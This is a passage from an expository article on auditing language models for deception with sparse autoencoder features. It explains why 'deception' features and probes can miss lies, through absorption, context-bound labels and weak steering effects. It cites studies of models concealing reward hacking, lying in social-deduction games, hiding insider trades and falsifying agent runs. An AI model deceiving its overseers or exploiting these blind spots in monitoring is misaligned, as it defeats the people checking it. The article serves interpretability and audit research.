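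One test of completeness inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while those that made it worse duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Larger SAEs also tend to merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could use six features, two of which fire for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine could instead use one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even though the model represents only six properties.

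Leask and colleagues looked for merged concepts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split the "Albert Einstein" direction into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

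What an auditor reports as "the deception feature" may therefore depend on the size of the SAE. A small SAE might have a single feature for deception, while a larger one has separate features for lying about finances and lying to a tester. Ablating one feature could then remove most of the concept when using the small SAE, but only a small part of it when using the larger one. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful and recommend trying several sizes. They studied only two fairly small language models and no SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

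### Does more training or more data help?

Agreement between SAEs should be compared with a random baseline, because even random directions have some similarity. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. With fewer dimensions, this similarity is higher.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses this kind of baseline for SAEs on a tiny transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when agreement between seeds was still no better than random. Agreement then rose for over 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar gap. When compute was limited, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity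 of decoder directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but measures of when the features fire and what they do improved more slowly.

Training on more data also increases the overlap in features between SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts of data, and label scores did not consistently improve with more.

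These figures may overstate how well two independent SAEs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Moderate similarity is also weak evidence that two features match. In one of the example pairs, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, one label is about medical topics and the other is about mathematical expressions and code.

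### Do matching features have the same effect?

Two features can have the same decoder direction but fire on different text, so ablating them could have quite different effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) found that features can match almost perfectly in direction and still have no causal effect. The share of such features was 9% in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

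*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an ablation carries over to another seed. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first feature. The test used vision models, so its percentages may not apply to language models.

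In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. A close match in direction did not guarantee a pass. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with a similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder failed.

Li also tried to test whether features keep the same label, using outlines of everyday objects in the images. Over 90% of the features did not fit any object category well enough to get a label. In the few pairs where both features had one, the labels matched in all 201 pairs that passed the ablation test and in 29 of the 30 that failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that two features can share a label without having the same effect.

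### How many features would pass by luck?

Suppose an auditor tests whether each of 65,536 features differs between honest and deceptive answers, and counts a difference as significant if p is below 0.01. Even if none of the features is related to deception, about 655 will pass (65,536 × 0.01). Many of their labels may sound relevant, especially to an auditor who reads the list looking for relevant ones.

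With 100 deceptive and 100 non-deceptive answers, the strongest of 65,536 unrelated features would typically differ between the two groups by about 0.6 standard deviations, which can look impressive. To check whether a finding could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle which answers count as deceptive, repeat the entire search, and compare the best feature from the real search with the best from each shuffled one. Comparing it with a single random feature would be too easy a test, because nobody picked that feature from thousands of candidates.

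The Bonferroni correction divides the desired error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive across 65,536 tests to at most 5%, the threshold is 0.05 / 65,536, or about 0.00000076. This works even if the features are correlated, but it misses many real effects that are too weak to meet the threshold.

An auditor who plans to investigate each candidate further may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. At a rate of 0.1, a list of 100 features should contain no more than about ten false positives on average, though the auditor won't know which ones.

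Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this rate with Model-X knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as controls. The test case was sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews:

1. Record the activation of each candidate feature on each sentence.
2. Give each feature a knockoff, a set of artificial activations with the same pattern of correlations with the other features. Generate it without using the sentiment labels, so that it adds no information about sentiment.
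3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the features and knockoffs together.
4. For each feature, subtract the size of its knockoff's weight in the classifier from the size of its own weight. Call the result W. A feature with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

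The last step counts the features that lose to their knockoffs by at least the threshold, and uses that count to estimate how many useless features have won by as much. Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M, and it selected 129. For 129 selections to meet the limit of 0.1, at most 11 features can have lost by the threshold or more.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these highly active features carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because the method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so it may leave out a real sentiment feature that another one duplicates. It can also miss weak effects. Enkhbayar also calls the features with the most negative W misleading, but under the method's assumptions, some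 useless features will have a negative W by chance.

The guarantee on the false discovery rate also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. The knockoffs are also random, so another draw could select a somewhat different set of features, and the paper reports only one draw. The initial cut to 512 features is another problem for audits because it removed 98% of the dictionary, including any feature that rarely fires, and a feature for deception might well be one of those.

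### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher did a search of this kind on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained, as a test case, to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that it does so. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed this objective and one that confessed to it. The researcher ran each answer through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens, and passed the average through a public SAE with 65,536 features.

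The researcher reported that 43 features passed the Bonferroni threshold and that the signal replicated across separate releases of the dataset. One of the five features listed as examples misses the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0000045, but the strongest has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, which chance does not plausibly explain. The features showed no difference on a dataset about exploiting the scoring system rather than concealing it.

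A small difference can produce a tiny p-value when the sample is large. The published code compares the two sets of answers as independent samples. With 3,573 answers in each set, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰ corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the activations were normally distributed, using this feature to pick the concealing answer from a random pair would work about 58% of the time.

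The feature's meaning is less clear than its significance. It fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Another of the 43 features fires on answers that praise the question and then change the subject. Evasive answers contain a lot of such language, so these features may detect a style of writing. The model was also processing only the answers, without the prompts, so it had nothing to conceal then.

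A comparison with the original Llama, which was not trained in concealment, supports this doubt for some features. On the same answers, the difference in the praise feature was half as large in the original model as in the test model (0.020 compared with 0.040). But for another feature, the difference was close to zero in the original model and 0.017 in the test model, so the training probably did change how the model represents these answers.

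The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the final answers. This doesn't refute the original result, because the two versions of a conversation differ only in the final answer. If that answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation makes the difference in activations ten times smaller. But an auditor who averaged this way would have found nothing, and in a real audit nobody knows in advance which part of a conversation to examine.

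Trying both options also doubles the number of tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.00000038. The strongest features would easily pass, but one of the five listed examples, with a p-value of 0.000000395, would narrowly fail.

The correction and the replication support the claim that some features activate differently in these two kinds of answer. They do not support a label such as "concealment", because the p-values would be the same under any label. They also do not show that changing the features would make the model conceal less, and the researcher did not claim this. The study used only one SAE, so we do not know how many of the 43 features would reappear in another.

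## Does the feature fire when its label says it should?

The search for concealment features used dishonest answers to look for features that respond to them. Auditors often start with a feature labelled "deception" instead, then run the model and check whether the feature fires. The feature can fire when the model is not deceiving anyone (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is (a miss).

False alarms usually get checked because someone reads the flagged transcript, as in Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview. If a feature doesn't fire when it should, nobody has a reason to check, and auditors report "deception features were not active" as reassurance.

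Suppose an auditor thinks that 20% of a model's answers are deceptive, and the feature fires on 5% of the honest ones. If it fires on 90% of the deceptive answers, the probability that an answer is deceptive falls from 20% to about 3% when the feature doesn't fire. If it fires on only 20% of the deceptive answers, the probability falls only to 17%, so the feature not firing is very weak evidence that an answer is honest. But when this second feature does fire, the probability rises to 50%, so those answers can still be worth following up.

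Reducing false alarms usually means missing more true cases, even with a good detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on runs in which an AI agent had falsified something. The probe ranked falsifying examples above the others about 98% of the time. It caught 57% of the falsifying runs when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when the threshold flagged 1%. An auditor who knew only the 98% figure would expect far fewer misses.

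### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

Some misses result from how SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing in cases that a more specific feature covers.

Suppose a model represents deception as the direction (1, 0) and hiding a trade as (0, 1). Hiding a trade is always deceptive, so the activation is (1, 1) for a hidden trade and (1, 0) for any other deception. An SAE with two features could represent this in two ways:

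| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of "deception" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of "hiding a trade" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations of the two features, other deception | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations of the two features, hidden trade | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty for a hidden trade (λ = 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, since 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). Absorption has the lower penalty, so training favours it. To compute the "deception" feature, the encoder only has to subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 for other deceptions and 0 for hidden trades.

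Chanin and colleagues prove that this holds if the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Their proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer, which exaggerates the benefit of absorption, but the example shows that absorption also helps when every direction has length 1.

An auditor who watched a trading agent's "deception" feature would see it fire on all sorts of lies except the ones under investigation. The auditor couldn't tell this from the label or its detection score, because random test passages would rarely include a hidden trade. The information is still in the SAE, but the auditor would have to know which specific feature to look for.

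Chanin and colleagues found real cases by studying spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its direction points only slightly towards "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature normally would, so it contributes about as much in that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, so the model was using the first-letter information absorbed into that feature.

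They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with more features or fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and a single other feature takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, adds a measure for partial absorption and for cases where several features take over.

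Partial absorption could also cause misses in an alarm system. In a synthetic test by Chanin and colleagues where the strength of the general concept varied slightly, the general feature fired at about 1.00 when its concept appeared alone but at only 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. An alarm that flags only unusually high activations, like the one for Mythos Preview, would miss the weaker signal.

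First letters are very different from deception, and Chanin and colleagues did not test whether real deception features have such gaps. But deception comes in many specific kinds, which is the structure that causes absorption.

### How often do features miss text like their own examples?

Absorption is one cause of misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses from any cause in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

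The writing model's prompt did not include a label. If it had, a passage that failed to activate the feature could have meant either that the feature was unreliable or that the label was wrong. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the prompt had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect that the labels were sometimes too general.

In a test of an SAE with about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. So about one in sixteen of these high-scoring features failed to fire on at least half of the passages written to resemble its own examples.

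With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. Practically none would score 0.2 or less, though, so chance can't explain the 23 worst.

The new passages might also have been poor imitations. To check, people rated passages without knowing their source. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

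Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers developed partly to address the problems of large SAEs. An auditor may want a large SAE because small ones lack features for rare concepts, but its features will tend to fire on less of the text that fits their labels.

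These averages are probably too favourable for auditing. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, as well as features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest SAEs, probably including many of the rare or context-dependent features that auditors need.

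The test also measures how well a feature recognises text like its own examples, which may not cover the concept in its label. If all the examples for a "deception" feature are news stories about fraud, the feature could score a perfect 1.0 and still fail to fire on any of the model's own lies.

### Labels that fail in new contexts

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for such mismatches in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The feature in the title is labelled "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff". When the researchers strongly suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on camera exposure settings.

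Another feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", shows both kinds of error. It fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", so it fires on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

In the most extreme false alarm, a feature labelled as being about climate change fires on almost 97% of all tokens. An auditor could catch this case by checking how often the feature fires, but not by reading the label.

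Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee-related features from the same layer. They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of a passage about coffee.

The researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are. They also found reliable features, including a different coffee feature that worked in English, German and Japanese. They argue that the labels of the reliable and unreliable features look equally trustworthy.

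The "coff" feature was probably labeled as a coffee feature because "coff" is usually part of "coffee" in ordinary web text. The mistake would show only in text where "coff" and coffee don't appear together, such as text about funerals, where "coff" is part of "coffin".

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make this argument more generally. They imagine a translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that fires on "doctor" would be indistinguishable from one that fires on "male". If a "doctor" neuron determines the gender of the translation, the model is biased, whereas with a "male" neuron the model may be using correct information about the person. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, can distinguish the two neurons.

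They also cite work in which a refusal feature found in chat data did not carry over to web text. An audit usually goes in the other direction, applying labels based on web text to a model's conversations.

### Talking about deception and deceiving

For deception, the most important change of context is from text about deception to deception by the model itself. A web page about a con artist is full of words such as "lied" and "tricked", but a model's lie may contain no such words and say only that the accounts are in order. If the explainer was shown mostly text about deceit, the label "deception" could be accurate for that kind of text but useless for telling whether the model is deceiving anyone.

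A test for this has to vary the setting separately from whether the statement is a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does so with statements from language models playing *Among Us*, a game in which impostors pose as crewmates. The dataset includes true statements by impostors and false statements by crewmates. A feature that tracks the deceptive role should fire on impostors' statements whether or not they are true, while one that tracks lying should fire on false statements from either side.

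Such data are hard to collect naturally because crewmates rarely lie. *Telling FIBS* therefore produced all 1,616 false crewmate statements by instructing a model to assert a specific falsehood. The paper uses the data to study probes, but the same design would work for SAE features.

### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labelled for deception fire when a model lies. They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which players have secret loyalties. The model reads an invented record of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. Two other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The model might win if it lies, but will probably lose if it admits its role.

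All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. Models also lied in versions of the game with other team names, such as Snails and Slugs. The rates are uncertain because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game doesn't show that models lie spontaneously, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. But it does produce clear lies that can be used to test the features.

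They then examined the lies of a Gemma 2 model using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. Features with these labels stayed silent in most cases:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. But a game about secret roles mentions secrecy throughout, and DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often the feature fired on truthful speeches, so it may have been responding to the game rather than to lying.

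The experiment doesn't show why the other features didn't fire. They may respond to writing about deception rather than to lying itself, more specific features may have absorbed the relevant cases, or the SAE may have no feature for this sort of lie. In each case, an auditor would have been correct to report that the deception features were inactive, even though the model was lying.

The same features also mostly did not fire on examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid insider trading from its managers. This is weaker evidence of a miss because Gemma was only reading another model's lies, so a feature for its own deception would not be expected to fire.

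### Could tuning the features stop the lies?

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the Snails and Slugs version. They picked more than 100 features related to deception, identity, scheming and similar concepts, and used a tuning dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire to turn each one down to its minimum or up to its maximum. The model either still claimed to be a Snail or produced broken text. Suppressing a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" made no difference. Sometimes the wording of the lie changed, so the features may affect how the model lies but not whether it lies.

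There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent. Turning up a feature labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up one labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest. The last case is some evidence that a deception label can predict a causal effect, though only in one direction.

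For comparison, the researchers suppressed a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them. This shows that the dashboard could change the model's output, but keeping the model from mentioning a topic is an easier test than changing what it does, as the deception features had to. The prompt also gave the model a strong reason to lie, and suppressing one feature leaves that reason in place.

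The negative result is harder to interpret because it is unclear how strong the interventions were. The dashboard sets each feature on a scale from −1 to +1, and the paper does not convert this into multiples of the feature's usual activation. The paper also does not give the number of trials for each feature. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no computing budget and call their findings preliminary. They also suggest that some features may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them stops the lie only by breaking the model's ability to play.

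### Can the features separate good from bad conduct without their labels?

In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, only identified it, or refused. They then mapped the activations of all the SAE features together in two dimensions, without using their labels. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate groups with SAEs for both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

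DeLeeuw and colleagues may be right to conclude that unlabelled activations can carry information that the labels miss, but this task doesn't show it for deception. Making an illegal trade is misconduct, whereas the deception in the original GPT-4 study came later, when the model reported to its managers. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These features may have separated the groups only because placing an order involves different text from refusing to place one. The researchers also did not test the separation on new prompts.

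*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) provides better evidence that SAE features contain information about lies. It selected 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit" and trained a classifier on all of them together. The classifier could detect lies in held-out examples from its dataset, although catching more than 99% of them meant false alarms on more than 10% of the honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that detectors trained on SAE features from Gemma 2 27B did about as well as, or slightly worse than, detectors trained on the original activations. Deception labels may therefore be good enough to choose a large pool of features for training a detector, even if no single feature in the pool can be relied on to fire when the model lies.

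### A case where the labels did better

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, got a more encouraging result from the small model Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. Their prompts gave the model a password, told it to keep the password hidden and then asked for it. They traced features from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the output, and kept 112 that could switch the model between hiding the password and revealing it.

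Suppressing the ten most common of these features made the model reveal the password in every case where it had hidden it. Suppressing only two of them, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the same effect, while other pairs from the ten succeeded 46% of the time on average. Amplifying the ten worked less well. It made the model hide the password in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in half of the cases where it had hidden it.

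Lim and colleagues tested only one steering strength, and chose the features partly because they had this effect. They also define deception broadly enough to include keeping a secret when told to. Most importantly, the prompts both mention secrecy and require it. Suppressing a feature that responds to the word "hidden" might make the model overlook the instruction and reveal the password, even if the feature had nothing to do with deception.

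## Does changing the feature change behaviour as the label predicts?

Lim and colleagues used labels to predict behaviour. They reasoned that if a feature represents secrecy, suppressing it should make the model reveal the password. Any feature that a model supposedly uses can be tested this way. But almost any edit changes the output somehow, so the result is weak evidence unless the tester decides beforehand which changes would support the label and which would count against it.

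### How to set up the test

Take a feature labelled "deception" and a model that sometimes denies its own mistakes. A sound test would include these steps:

1. Write down the expected change before running anything, including its direction. Subtracting the feature should make false denials rarer, and adding it should make them more common.
2. Ablate or steer the feature while keeping the SAE's error term.
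3. Make edits of the same size with control features that have unrelated labels but are about as active on the same prompts.
4. Try several strengths in both directions.
5. Measure what should stay the same if the label is right, such as fluency, factual accuracy and the rate of refusals.

Matching the control feature to the labelled feature for activity matters most in ablation tests. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so almost any active feature would have a larger effect than one chosen at random.

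The tester also has to choose what to replace the feature's activation with. Zero-ablation sets it to zero, while mean-ablation sets it to its average over some reference prompts. For a feature that rarely fires, the average is close to zero and the choice hardly matters. But if a feature is almost always on, with an average activation of 4 and a current activation of 4.5, zero-ablation removes 4.5 and mean-ablation removes only 0.5. Zero-ablation may put the model in a state it never normally reaches, so any damage could come from that unusual state rather than from the lost information.

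Mean-ablation avoids that problem, but its result depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. An evaluation-awareness feature is high throughout test prompts, so replacing it with its average over those prompts leaves it high, and the behaviour will probably not change. An average over ordinary conversations would be a better reference.

Strong steering can also push a model outside its normal range. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering has little effect, but at high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who saw only that output might conclude that the feature makes the model talk about schools.

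### A deception test with controls

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a test with several of these safeguards. They gave Gemma 2 9B simple factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Earlier researchers had built a probe that uses the model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the SAE features that align with this probe are also the ones that determine the model's answer.

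One ranking ordered the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe. Another ordered them by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100s shared only 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

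They then ablated features from both lists and compared the results with those from ablating control sets of the same size. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and the ablation removed only about 6% of the activation's length on average, so the flips don't seem to come from general damage to the model.

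The features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. An auditor who ablated the probe-only features and checked only the probe would think the intervention had worked, although the model's answers had hardly changed.

The 1% for random features is a weak baseline. Ablating them barely changed the model's output probabilities, as one would expect if most of them were inactive. Differences in activity may also explain part of the gap between the other sets. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account in choosing 16 features that contribute to the probe, ablating them flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. The check for damage is also lenient, since a model can lose much of its ability and still produce one of two words.

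### Why recorded activations can't settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of which features fire during which behaviours generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Such records therefore can't generally replace running the interventions, even though running every one takes a lot of compute.

A small example shows why. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is 0 on every prompt an auditor has recorded. The output the auditor cares about, perhaps the model's tendency to refuse, always equals x₁. Both of these functions fit the record perfectly:

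F(x) = x₁

G(x) = x₁ + 5x₂

The auditor then steers the model by adding 1 to x₂. The output stays the same if the model computes F and rises by 5 if it computes G. A version of G with −5 in place of 5 would fit the record equally well, but its output would fall. Correlations, significance tests and probes can't distinguish these functions because these methods use only the record.

The general version works the same way. Let V be the set of directions in which the recorded activations differ from each other, let a be one of those activations, and let ζ be any vector at right angles to V. Then the function

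F′(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − a)

agrees with F on every recorded activation. But if an intervention changes the activation by ū on average, its effect under F′ differs from its effect under F by ūᵀζ. Unless ū lies entirely within V, some choice of ζ makes that difference any number at all, positive or negative.

In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others of the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could differ in at most ten independent directions, in a space of thousands of dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. An auditor with millions of recorded tokens would cover far more directions, so the theorem would matter less.

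Correlations can mislead even when the records are complete. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always rise and fall together, but only x₂ affects the output. Raising x₁ alone then does nothing, even though a probe that reads x₁ predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1. Features for related concepts often fire together, so an auditor could easily pick the one that has no effect.

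### Working out an ablation by hand

An auditor with access to the model's internals has more than a record of activations, and can calculate how sensitive the output is to each of them. Guo and colleagues define an intervention's attribution as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Here H is the model's activation on a prompt, Δ(H) is the edit, and F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast F changes as each number in H increases. The predicted change for one prompt is the sum of each part of the edit times the matching part of the gradient, and E is the average over prompts. One backward pass, the calculation that provides gradients during training, is enough to predict the change for every feature on a prompt.

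In one of their examples, the activation H is a single number, 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is F(H) = H²/4. The gradient is then H/2, and zero-ablation changes the activation by −H.

| Activation H | Edit −H | Gradient H/2 | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

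The predicted change, α, is −1, which has the right sign but is twice the actual average change of −0.5. The formula overestimates the change because it uses only the gradient at the start of the edit, which is 1, and the gradient falls to 0 by the end.

A linear probe does better here. The line through the two recorded points has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying that by the average edit of −1 gives the correct answer, −0.5. This works because ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0, a value already in the record. Neither method would predict well if the activation were steered to 10, which is outside the recorded range.

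### How accurate are the gradient predictions?

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. When they ablated one feature at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions based on a probe were right in only 17–35% of cases.

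The probe did worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time, partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Many of its failures were therefore missing predictions, not predictions in the wrong direction. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but the direction they implied still conflicted with the gradient's in 16–54% of cases.

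The gradient predicted the size of the effect less reliably. Within a task, the average correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

A feature can rank as important but have almost no effect on the model's answer. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method based on how activations vary with the answer selected 39 features for this type of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both effects closely.

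Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The gradient method failed on another prompt from the same set, a sentence about the language of Italy. It predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely. The method's predictions can therefore fail when an auditor removes several features at once, even if they work for single features.

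Gradient estimates also fail at high steering strengths. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked whether the gradient identified which feature on a shortlist had the largest steering effect. It did so in all 28 when they moved each feature by one standard deviation. When they moved each feature by its highest observed activation, the gradient was right in 16, and at five times that activation it was right in only 5, compared with about 3 for random picks. Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, so the gradient would probably have been of little use in predicting that result. It is better suited to choosing which features to test than to replacing the tests.

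The choice of output for the gradient also matters. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2's SAE features. They used three standard attribution methods to rank the features by importance to the classifiers. For comparison, they steered 116 features and measured how far each shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful".

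For the more complex of two classifiers, the three methods' results correlated fairly well with each other (0.42 to 0.80) but only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28), and they did not predict the direction of the effects. A likely reason is that these methods explain the classifier, whereas Guo and colleagues calculated gradients through the language model itself. If several such methods agree on a feature, an auditor has learned that the classifier relies on it, but the language model may not.

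### Accurate labels for features that do nothing

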